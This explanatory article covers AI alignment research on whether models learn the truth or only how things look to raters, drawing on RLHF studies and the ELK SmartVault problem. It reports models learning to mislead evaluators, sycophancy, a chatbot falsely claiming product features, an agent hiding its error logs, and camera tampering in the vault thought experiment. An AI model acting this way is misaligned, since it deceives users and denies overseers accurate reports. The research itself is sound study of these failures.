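# A model's concept of a fact and its concept of how that fact appears

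## What is the difference between a concept of a fact and a concept of its appearance?

An AI model can internally represent whether something is the case, and also whether it would seem to be the case to an observer. A model that answers medical questions, for instance, might represent both whether its user is unharmed and whether the people who review its conversations would think so. The two representations differ only when the reviewers are wrong, and then it matters a good deal which one the model's behaviour depends on. The subject belongs partly to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and partly to alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend.

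### Labels, rewards and where they come from

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict how a text continues. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the results. In supervised training, each example has a label, the answer treated as correct, such as "harmed" or "unharmed" for a conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a reward, a number that rates it, and the algorithm makes highly rated kinds of output more likely.

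A rater is a person whose judgments supply the labels and rewards. A grader is any process, human or automatic, that scores an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, raters typically compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict those picks, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, this procedure optimises for responses that the rater endorses.

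Some medical labels record the fact much more directly than others. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients, which already showed whether each patient had died or had a complication. For a model that detects eye disease in diabetics, specialists had to grade 128,175 photographs, so each label was an expert's opinion of a picture. The notes that AI systems now write after a doctor's visit have no single right text to compare with, and clinicians cannot read them all. Hospitals and vendors therefore use other AI models as graders, and some teams train on the resulting scores. Ratings of chatbot conversations are like the labels for the eye photographs or the notes, because hardly anyone checks what happened to the user afterwards.

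### Features and probes

While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a pattern in these activations that varies with some property of the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word for several objects, from single artificial neurons to parts of a larger circuit. The most useful sense here is a direction, meaning an arrow *v* in activation space. The product *v·a* measures how far the activations *a* lie along the arrow, and it rises and falls with the property.

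A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through Google's Gemini, saved the activations from a middle layer, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from them. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the activations at each word or word fragment and averages the results. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. These probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

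Probes began as a research tool. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers used them between about 2016 and 2019 to test whether a layer's activations contained information about grammar or sentence length, and catalogued much of what they found. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that the mere presence of information has to be interpreted carefully.

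Suppose a developer wants a probe for "the user is unharmed". She collects conversations, asks raters to mark them, and fits the probe to the marks. Fitting finds whatever direction best reproduces the marks. The developer calls that direction "unharmed", which may or may not be an accurate name.

### The state concept and the appearance concept

The state concept (S) is a model's internal representation of whether something is true. The appearance concept (A) is its internal representation of whether that thing would seem true to a given observer with given evidence. "The user looks unharmed" is therefore short for "these raters, reading this transcript, would judge the user unharmed". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) similarly distinguishes what a human should believe about a situation from what a human would believe after watching a video of it.

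How a fact appears depends on the observer and the evidence, which are easy to leave out, and experiments show that both matter. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, the MIT Media Lab asked 300 people without medical training to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. The lay readers could not reliably tell the sources apart, and they rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The study's preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), reports that they also showed a strong tendency to follow the potentially harmful advice. The inaccurate answers looked like sound advice to the lay readers but not to the physicians, although both groups read the same text.

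Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept the observer fixed and changed the evidence. Participants shopped in a simulated online store for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot. After deciding, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. The first ratings alone could not have distinguished the two chatbots tested. They averaged 3.74 for a chatbot trained on ratings given before the outcome was known, and 3.69 for one trained on ratings informed by a simulated outcome. In the second ratings, the average fell to 2.65 for the former and was almost unchanged at 3.71 for the latter. The regret rates were 64 percent and 23 percent, respectively.

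Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the distinction into symbols. Let *s* be the whole course of events, *O(s)* the part of it that reaches the observer, and *G(s)* the true value of what happened. After seeing *O(s)*, the observer gives each possible course of events *s′* some probability *B(s′ | O(s))*. The value that the observer expects is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′.

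For the medical chatbot, let *G* be 1 if the user is unharmed and 0 if not. S represents the fact *G(s)*, and A represents *G_obs(s)*, the probability the rater assigns to "unharmed" after reading the transcript. If the user is harmed but the rater is 90 percent sure they are fine, *G* is 0 and *G_obs* is 0.9, so the overestimation error is 0.9. If the user is unharmed but the rater gives that only a 20 percent chance, the underestimation error is 0.8. Unlike *G*, *G_obs* depends directly on the evidence *O* and the belief *B*.

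### Four kinds of conversation

A user is either harmed or not, and either looks harmed to the raters or does not. That gives four cases.

| | Looks unharmed to the raters | Looks harmed to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Is unharmed** | A user asks whether two cold remedies are safe together. The model correctly points out that both contain the same painkiller and advises taking only one. The user does so and recovers. | A playwright asks for help with a scene and types a character's lines about an overdose. The raters see only the last few messages, without the opening request, and take the lines for a real emergency. |
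| **Is harmed** | A user feels well and asks whether he can stop his blood-pressure tablets. The model confidently tells him that he can. He thanks it warmly, and a month later he has a stroke. | A user follows the model's advice on a dose and comes back to the same conversation to report that she is dizzy and vomiting. |

The conversations with the playwright and the man with the blood-pressure tablets are separating cases, in which the fact and its appearance differ. In the other two conversations, a model with only S would respond the same way as a model with only A.

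The man with the tablets is invented, but the medical literature contains a similar case. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old who bought sodium bromide online and took it as part of a change in his diet. Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. A rater reading his conversation with the chatbot at the time would have seen no symptoms. A toxicologist might still have worried, which is another example of the observer term.

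Such cases are hard to count because transcripts show only how an exchange appears. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for signs that the exchange had distorted users' beliefs or actions. It found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent. The paper treats these figures as a likely lower bound, since a person who regrets following the advice may never return to say so. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, they gave more thumbs-up than usual to exchanges with the potential to distort their judgment. Approval fell below the usual level where users seemed to have acted on the model's value judgments or scripts, but stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. This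 makes sense, because the harm was to the judgment those users relied on when rating the conversation.

The opposite mismatch, where things are fine but look bad, gets less attention. Kramár and colleagues encountered it with their probes, because requests for help attacking a computer system closely resemble legitimate requests for help defending one. It can also arise in training. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, regardless of what human evaluators thought. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The model had learned to find the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

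### What the sensor records, what the rater believes, what score comes out

"Appearance" covers at least three things, and a model could represent any of them separately. One is the content of a record, such as a transcript, a camera image or a log file. Another is the belief a rater forms from the record. A third is the score that reaches the training algorithm.

A user might describe chest pain and then stop replying. A search of the transcript for complaints or reports of injury would find nothing. An experienced rater who reads it believes that the user came to harm. But the rating form covers only whether the model's replies were polite and factually accurate, and they were, so the conversation gets full marks.

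Lang and colleagues give an example in which the same record can lead to different beliefs. An AI agent has to install some software and can send its error messages to a place where nobody sees them. The human evaluator gets a log without errors. A trusting evaluator concludes that nothing went wrong, and a suspicious one concludes that the agent hid a failure. A model that represents only "the log contains no error" therefore does not yet represent what either evaluator believes.

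Scores can differ from beliefs when the scoring procedure leaves something out. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine an AI system whose note of a doctor's visit omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the grader's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note can pass, even though a clinician who compared it with the visit would object at once. They cite a paediatrics evaluation in which AI graders with a pass-or-fail instruction passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Human raters also take shortcuts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that a tired rater may fall back on the rule that longer is better, and the reward model then learns to favour length.

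Showing that a feature does not track the fact does not show which appearance it tracks. Different appearances also need different remedies. Better cameras improve the record but don't make raters more careful, and a rater's care is of little help if the form has no box for what she noticed.

### Having a concept and using it

Knowing whether a model has both concepts is not enough to determine which of them a particular feature, answer or goal draws on.

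Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a small example. A language model asked what happens when you break a mirror may answer that you get seven years of bad luck. If asked whether that is true, the same model may well answer that it is a superstition, though this second exchange is hypothetical. Such a model would have the correct information, but its first answer would be based on how texts about broken mirrors usually continue.

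The medical chatbot could be in the same position. If asked, it could correctly predict both how the man with the blood-pressure tablets will be in a month and how the raters will mark the conversation, which would require S as well as A. But its advice to him might still depend only on the predicted mark, even though it understands the difference between harm and the appearance of harm.

This limits what a successful probe can show. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers in the layers of a network, and points out that a probe may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it. Finding S in the chatbot would show that information about the user's welfare is available inside it, but not whether the chatbot's answers or goals depend on that information. The question about goals is harder to settle, because training rewards the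 verdict whether or not it is right.

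## Why do the two concepts agree on the training data?

A rater's label records her opinion of a transcript, and the training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong. S and A still agree on nearly all of this data, because raters judge most conversations correctly and developers discard many of the conversations that raters disagree about.

### How developers make and filter labels

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a careful version of the process at the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses on a six-step scale. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and they could search the web to check facts. The researchers dropped any pair in which an annotator found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, and they discarded the pair if even those three were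 more than two points apart. They also excluded ties when training their reward models. The remaining scores agree closely, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to the filtering.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) also removed 15 percent of its samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses, and two medical answers that differ only in a dose might well count as similar.

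Some raters will take the playwright's lines for a real emergency and others will suspect fiction, so a filter of this kind probably removes that conversation. If one of the three raters for the man with the tablets is a pharmacist, she will object, and the filter will remove his conversation too. But three lay raters may all agree that he is fine, and then his conversation stays in the data with the label "unharmed".

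The filter uses agreement between raters as a proxy for correctness. Suppose three raters each make random mistakes in 5 percent of conversations. All three will make a mistake in the same conversation about once in 8,000. But a fluent wrong answer with a 90 percent chance of misleading any one rater will mislead all three 73 percent of the time. Filtering therefore removes most careless errors but leaves many that the raters share.

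Keeping only the unanimous cases also removes many of the conversations in which mistakes matter most. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

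### Identical labels, identical training

Suppose that the filter works perfectly. It leaves 10,000 conversations, and every label matches the fact. For each conversation the model gives every possible label a probability, and training lowers the log-loss

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over all conversations,

where xᵢ is the text of conversation *i*, yᵢ is its label, and p is the probability that the model gave to that label. Confident correct predictions cost almost nothing, and confident wrong ones cost a lot.

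The raters and the facts both enter this formula only through yᵢ. If an all-knowing doctor had supplied the labels instead, every yᵢ would be the same, and so would every adjustment to the model's numbers. A developer who wants the model to learn whether users are unharmed and a developer who wants it to learn what raters think would run the same computation and, from the same starting point, get the same model. This is also true of reinforcement learning if every reward matches what a perfectly informed judge would have given. How the finished model treats the man with the tablets then depends on something other than the labels, such as what it had learned beforehand.

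### What fifty wrong labels cost

Now suppose 50 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and the errors follow a rule that a reader could find in the transcripts. For example, the raters might mark a harmed user "unharmed" whenever he ends by thanking the model warmly.

One learner gets every fact right and treats the labels as facts plus random errors. Its loss is lowest when it assumes the true error rate, 0.5 percent, and so gives a probability of 0.995 to the label that matches the fact. Each of the 9,950 correct labels then adds −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms), for a total of about 50 nats. Each of the 50 wrong labels adds −ln 0.005, or about 5.3 nats, for a total of about 265. The overall loss is about 315 nats, or 454 bits. A second learner predicts what the raters will mark. It predicts all 10,000 labels correctly with near certainty, so its loss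 is close to zero.

The result depends on how predictable the errors are.

| Errors in the labels | Loss when predicting the fact plus random slips | Loss when predicting the raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 nats | about 0 nats |
| 50, all predictable from the transcript | 315 nats | about 0 nats |
| 50, all within a recognisable group of 100 conversations | 315 nats | 69 nats |
| 50, scattered at random | 315 nats | 315 nats |

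Random errors don't help A, because nobody can predict them, but they don't help S either. *SIMIT* (2026) cites a related result from learning theory, that label noise independent of the input doesn't change the best solution, even at substantial noise rates. Raters' labels can favour A or leave the two concepts tied, but no pattern of rater error favours S. More labels from the same raters would not change this, and impossibility theorems limit what better data can do.

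The calculation assumes that the learner can model the raters and trains long enough to fit half a percent of the data. It is plausible that the learner can model them, since a reward model is designed to imitate raters. The calculation also does not distinguish a learner that represents the raters' beliefs from one that represents the facts and adds an exception for users who say thank you. Both would have a loss near zero and would label the man with the tablets unharmed.

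Real raters' errors seem partly predictable. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that people take confidently worded statements to be truer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users judged answers from an AI system that was right half the time. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Wrong answers made up the smallest share of those they accepted when they saw arguments both for and against. A one-sided defence of an answer is visible in the transcript, so a learner could use it to predict where raters go wrong.

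### Approval and correctness in experiments

Training on raters' verdicts could raise approval without raising correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The rewards imitated human judgment. For the questions, the researchers separately used two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of such arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

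The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but the evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
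| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on outputs from after RLHF as on those from before, so carelessness does not explain the change. Before RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and the evidence the models made up was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

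In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut off each story so early that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models did not see the story at all. Chandna and colleagues gave the model and the reward models the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, along with the reward. They reran only one of the three settings, without the human evaluators. When they removed the full text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result.

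In a response printed with another version of the critique, the original researchers said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check a long document either. That is true of some rating work, but withholding the story makes the size of the effect a poor guide to training in which the grader can see the evidence. A reward model without the story can reward only how convincing an argument seems. If it has the story, the answer it finds convincing is more often correct, so training for approval also improves correctness.

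A follow-up to the online-store experiment avoids part of this problem, because the chatbot had the information and only the buyer lacked it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took chatbots trained for buyers' immediate satisfaction and controlled what the chatbots knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the buyer wanted, one chatbot claimed that it had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases before RLHF and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the figures were 20.9 and 84.5 percent. Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model took to be true. They concluded that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. If they are right, S survived the training, but the sales talk no longer depended on it. The evidence comes from small models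 in a simulated store.

Research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, traces how a bias in ratings gets into a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, let *g* be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let *r* be the reward, and β the strength with which training pushes towards high rewards. For small β,

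change in the average of *g* ≈ β · Cov(*g*, *r*),

where the covariance is taken over the responses that the model would have given before this training. It is positive when endorsing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. It is close to zero if the model almost never endorses the false belief to begin with, since training then has little to amplify.

For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average. On the rest, where corrections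 had scored higher, agreement became less common, which made the chatbot more truthful.

This bias is hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied questions on which reward models scored the correct answer higher when the user made no suggestion. It found that the reward signal and the bias towards agreement lie along the same line in activation space, so simple linear edits do not separate them. Replacing human raters with an AI model doesn't necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model labelled responses under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

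Outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' reactions, which they distinguish from the judgments of hired annotators. The most extreme version is to reward only a change in someone's beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that doing this substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication.

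### What the model learned before the rewards

Before reward training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that text is full of separating cases. In a detective story, everyone might take a murder for an accident until the last chapter. A medical case report might describe a patient who seemed well and collapsed a week later. The model needs some grasp of what the characters believe to predict what they say, and some grasp of what happened to predict the ending. It can therefore learn both S and A before any rater sees its answers.

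If a model already has the concept of an unharmed user, that might protect it from learning raters' mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. For such a model, the simplest account of the labels may be the concept it already has, plus a little noise. Experiments in which a weaker model trains a stronger one offer some support. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original result, in which a model at the level of GPT-4 was trained on the labels of one at the level of GPT-2, errors included, and still recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. One explanation is that training stopped before the stronger model had learned all the errors.

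However, the stronger models in such experiments avoid only some of their teachers' mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect models to pick up systematic ones, such as a preference for agreement, because learning a simple rule then reduces the loss a lot. Even if a model has both concepts, the rewards could tie its behaviour to either one. Advice based on A gets the same reward as advice based on S where the labels coincide, and more where raters err predictably. Pretraining may make S easier to reach, but it also provides a lot of information about how people judge what they read.

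In a small experiment by Harris and colleagues, a language model had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong sum varied with the suggestibility of a simulated evaluator, and it sometimes exceeded the reward for a correct objection. After training without any description of the evaluator, the model wrongly endorsed sums 47.9 percent of the time. In another version, each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompts described one who could not be swayed. The rate then averaged 21.6 percent, although three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic. This improvement need not mean that the model had switched from A to S, because the verdict of an evaluator who cannot be misled always matches the fact.

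## Can better training data separate the two?

If training on ordinary conversations cannot separate S from A, developers could add correctly labelled cases where the two differ. For example, they might phone users a month later and label the conversation with the man on blood-pressure tablets "harmed". A model that predicts what lay raters think would get this example wrong, while a model that tracks the user's health would get it right. This works against that appearance concept, but "a follow-up call would find the user unharmed" is also an appearance concept, and it fits the new labels perfectly. Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, argued in 2021 that each successive improvement to the data runs into this problem. In 2026 other researchers proved a version of the claim.

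### The vault, the diamond and the camera

The 2021 argument uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and too many sensors and controls for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that uses the camera's footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated videos.

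A search like this can find plans that people don't understand. One plan might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might feed the camera a false picture. The predicted video would look as good as if the diamond were safe, so the ratings cannot rule these plans out. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system supposed to guard it.

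Christiano and colleagues propose instead to use information that the predictor already has. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, the predictor can forecast this only by accounting for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They suggest adding a reporter, a component that learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

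The simplest way to train a reporter is with easy questions. A weak AI system runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and notice any tampering. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Ideally, it will still answer correctly when a stronger system runs the vault and people can no longer follow what happens. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents what is going on and the reporter only has to translate that into answers.

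### Two reporters with the same answers

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor and the human as two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. Given the values of some nodes, you can calculate how likely each value of the others is. Real minds and models are messier, but this simplification lets us say exactly what a reporter does.

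The two networks may divide up the world differently. The human's might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a node for every point in space, each recording what is there.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and checks which of the human's options covers that place. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. Let *z* be everything the predictor has inferred, *a* the actions and *v(z)* the predicted video. Then

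direct translator: answer = *T(z)*

human simulator: answer = *H(a, v(z))*.

In the medical example, a reporter that answers from S is a direct translator, and one that answers from A is a human simulator.

On the easy questions, people can tell what happened, so *T* and *H* give the same answers and have the same loss. If people do make a mistake, *H* copies it and has the lower loss. Once the stronger system is in charge and swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, *T* answers that the diamond is gone and *H* answers that it is still there. An owner who chose plans using *H* would again reward any tampering that people cannot detect.

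Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside because they think the tie is the deeper problem. If training somewhat favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a few errors. An error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be low enough for a reporter that needed only 10,000 examples, but one that needed a billion would require far cleaner data.

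They also suggest ways to reduce the damage. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is sure that an alternative is better, so that copying people's arbitrary choices would no longer be rewarded. An AI critic could point out how a judgment might be wrong. Developers could look for the few examples that most affect how the reporter answers confusing questions, and check those again. At best, these measures would let a reporter that answers from the facts once again score as well in training as one that predicts people's judgments.

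### Labels from someone who knows the trick

Christiano and colleagues test training methods through a thought experiment, played as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker tries to describe a possible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. Training on easy questions doesn't rule out the human simulator, which also answers them correctly, so the builder looks for questions that the simulator would get wrong.

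The builder's first proposal is to have a trusted operator run the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator then labels what happened, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. If observers each thought of three weaknesses at random, they would consider the right one 3 percent of the time, so a reporter that imitated them would get most of these examples wrong.

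However, the reporter could imitate a more thorough human. A human can understand the operator's trick, so a reporter that reasons in human terms and checks all 100 weaknesses will find it. Checking everything a person could think of would take too much computation, so this reporter checks as much as it can and will sometimes miss a trick. Christiano and colleagues argue that this will happen only when the predictor has missed the trick too. If the predictor correctly forecast that the video would look normal, it must have identified the weakness, and then the reporter can identify it as well. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. Either way, the training example doesn't favour the direct translator.

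The two reporters give different answers later, when a system with superhuman knowledge exploits a physical effect in transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. If no human knows about the effect, even the most thorough human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

A pharmacist could do the operator's job for the medical chatbot by writing conversations designed to fool lay raters, with confident bad advice and a grateful user, and labeling them herself. These examples would rule out the concept "lay raters would judge the user unharmed", but not "a pharmacist who considered everything known about these drugs would judge the user unharmed". The second concept gives the wrong answer when two drugs harm the user through an interaction that no pharmacist has discovered but the model has learned from data.

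### Help from AI assistants

The builder's second proposal is to increase what humans know. AI assistants could help people run experiments, consider arguments and form new hypotheses, and the operator could then devise tricks that rely on the new knowledge. A reporter limited to what humans understood before would get those examples wrong. The assistants might be untrustworthy, but researchers have suggested ways to address this, such as breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work.

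Their counterexample is that the predictor and the assistants may need different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learns through gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks. The assistants add to human knowledge by something more like science, in steps that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

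Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only a little more than training the predictor alone, because some developers would do without an honest reporter if it were very expensive. On that budget, even well-assisted humans may lack some of the information the predictor has. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans the budget allows would fit every label and still miss tampering that can be detected only with that information.

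This counterexample is easier to dispute than the previous one because it rests on a guess about relative efficiency. Christiano and colleagues accepted that someone might find a good argument that groups of humans can learn anything gradient descent can, but had not seen one.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could try to adopt its results. The builder's third proposal does this with a speculative method called imitative generalisation. An algorithm searches for the change to the human's picture of the world that it estimates would most improve the human's predictions of the videos. The operator then uses the new picture to operate the vault and label the results. If the search had as much computing power as the predictor's training, the human's picture might become as good as the predictor's.

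The picture of the world that best predicts videos might not include a diamond. It might consist of unfamiliar quantities, none of which corresponds to "robber" or "room". Or the old words might remain but refer to different things, which would be worse if nobody noticed. A person using this picture could predict the footage accurately and still be unable to label whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching such a model to familiar concepts ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or a model uses to describe the world. They see some hope for the task. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program we might recognise within a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. They lacked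 a procedure for recognising the right match that would work for every model. Without one, people would again have to label examples and train a reporter on them, and that reporter might again be a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered changing the training process instead of the data, by adding penalties on a reporter's complexity, its running time and its use of the last stages of the predictor's computation.

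### Telling the model how good each judge was

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 274,000 dollars in prizes and honourable mentions. *ELK prize results* also describes a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family rewarded reporters for distinguishing pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, and several others concerned the data.

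One idea was to collect judgments from increasingly careful evaluators, *H(1)*, *H(2)* and so on up to *H(N)*, and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate some evaluator *H(M)* who is a little better than any in the data but can still be fooled. Developers could prevent this by attaching the evaluator's number, *n*, to each judgment. The reporter would then have to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes separately, and the developers could ask it for the judgment at a very high *n*. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter may learn how the labels were produced for each *n*. A number far outside the range would never have come up in that process, so the reporter might treat it as a typing error.

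The experiments by Harris and colleagues, which described the evaluator in each training prompt, are a small test of this idea. In their arithmetic task, the reward was 1 for objecting to a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 for endorsing it, depending on the evaluator. Objecting therefore already had the higher reward during training when the evaluator was less suggestible. The model had to learn to use the description, and then to do so for an evaluator somewhat stricter than any in training. The vault is a harder problem because every evaluator in its training data would miss the tampering that matters.

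Their other experiment required more extrapolation. They trained a model on political articles that all leaned left or right, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for an unbiased one. An AI grader judged 64.8 percent of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels. The model did not treat "unbiased" as an error, presumably because it had already learned the word. Models may therefore extrapolate better from descriptions in ordinary language than from bare numbers. But the same model had scored 82.0 percent before training on the slanted articles, so the labels only partly offset the effect of the slanted data.

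Another proposal was to train reporters in simulated worlds, where the developers know every fact. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build simulations that are varied and realistic enough. If the predictor also learned from real footage, the reporter might translate directly in the simulations and imitate humans elsewhere. Developers could similarly train a medical model on actors playing patients, because the script specifies whether each patient is really ill. But a model that can tell actors from real patients could learn a separate rule for each.

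### Influence diagrams, truth and honesty

The failure of a builder's proposal left open whether the next one would succeed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaces the game with a formal model and proves a limit on a class of training methods.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it decides. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system can guess it reasonably well. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. A variable the questioner cannot observe is called latent. Better instruments can make a latent variable observable.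 Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The follow-up calls to the chatbot's users are a similar improvement, though some variables of interest will probably always be latent.

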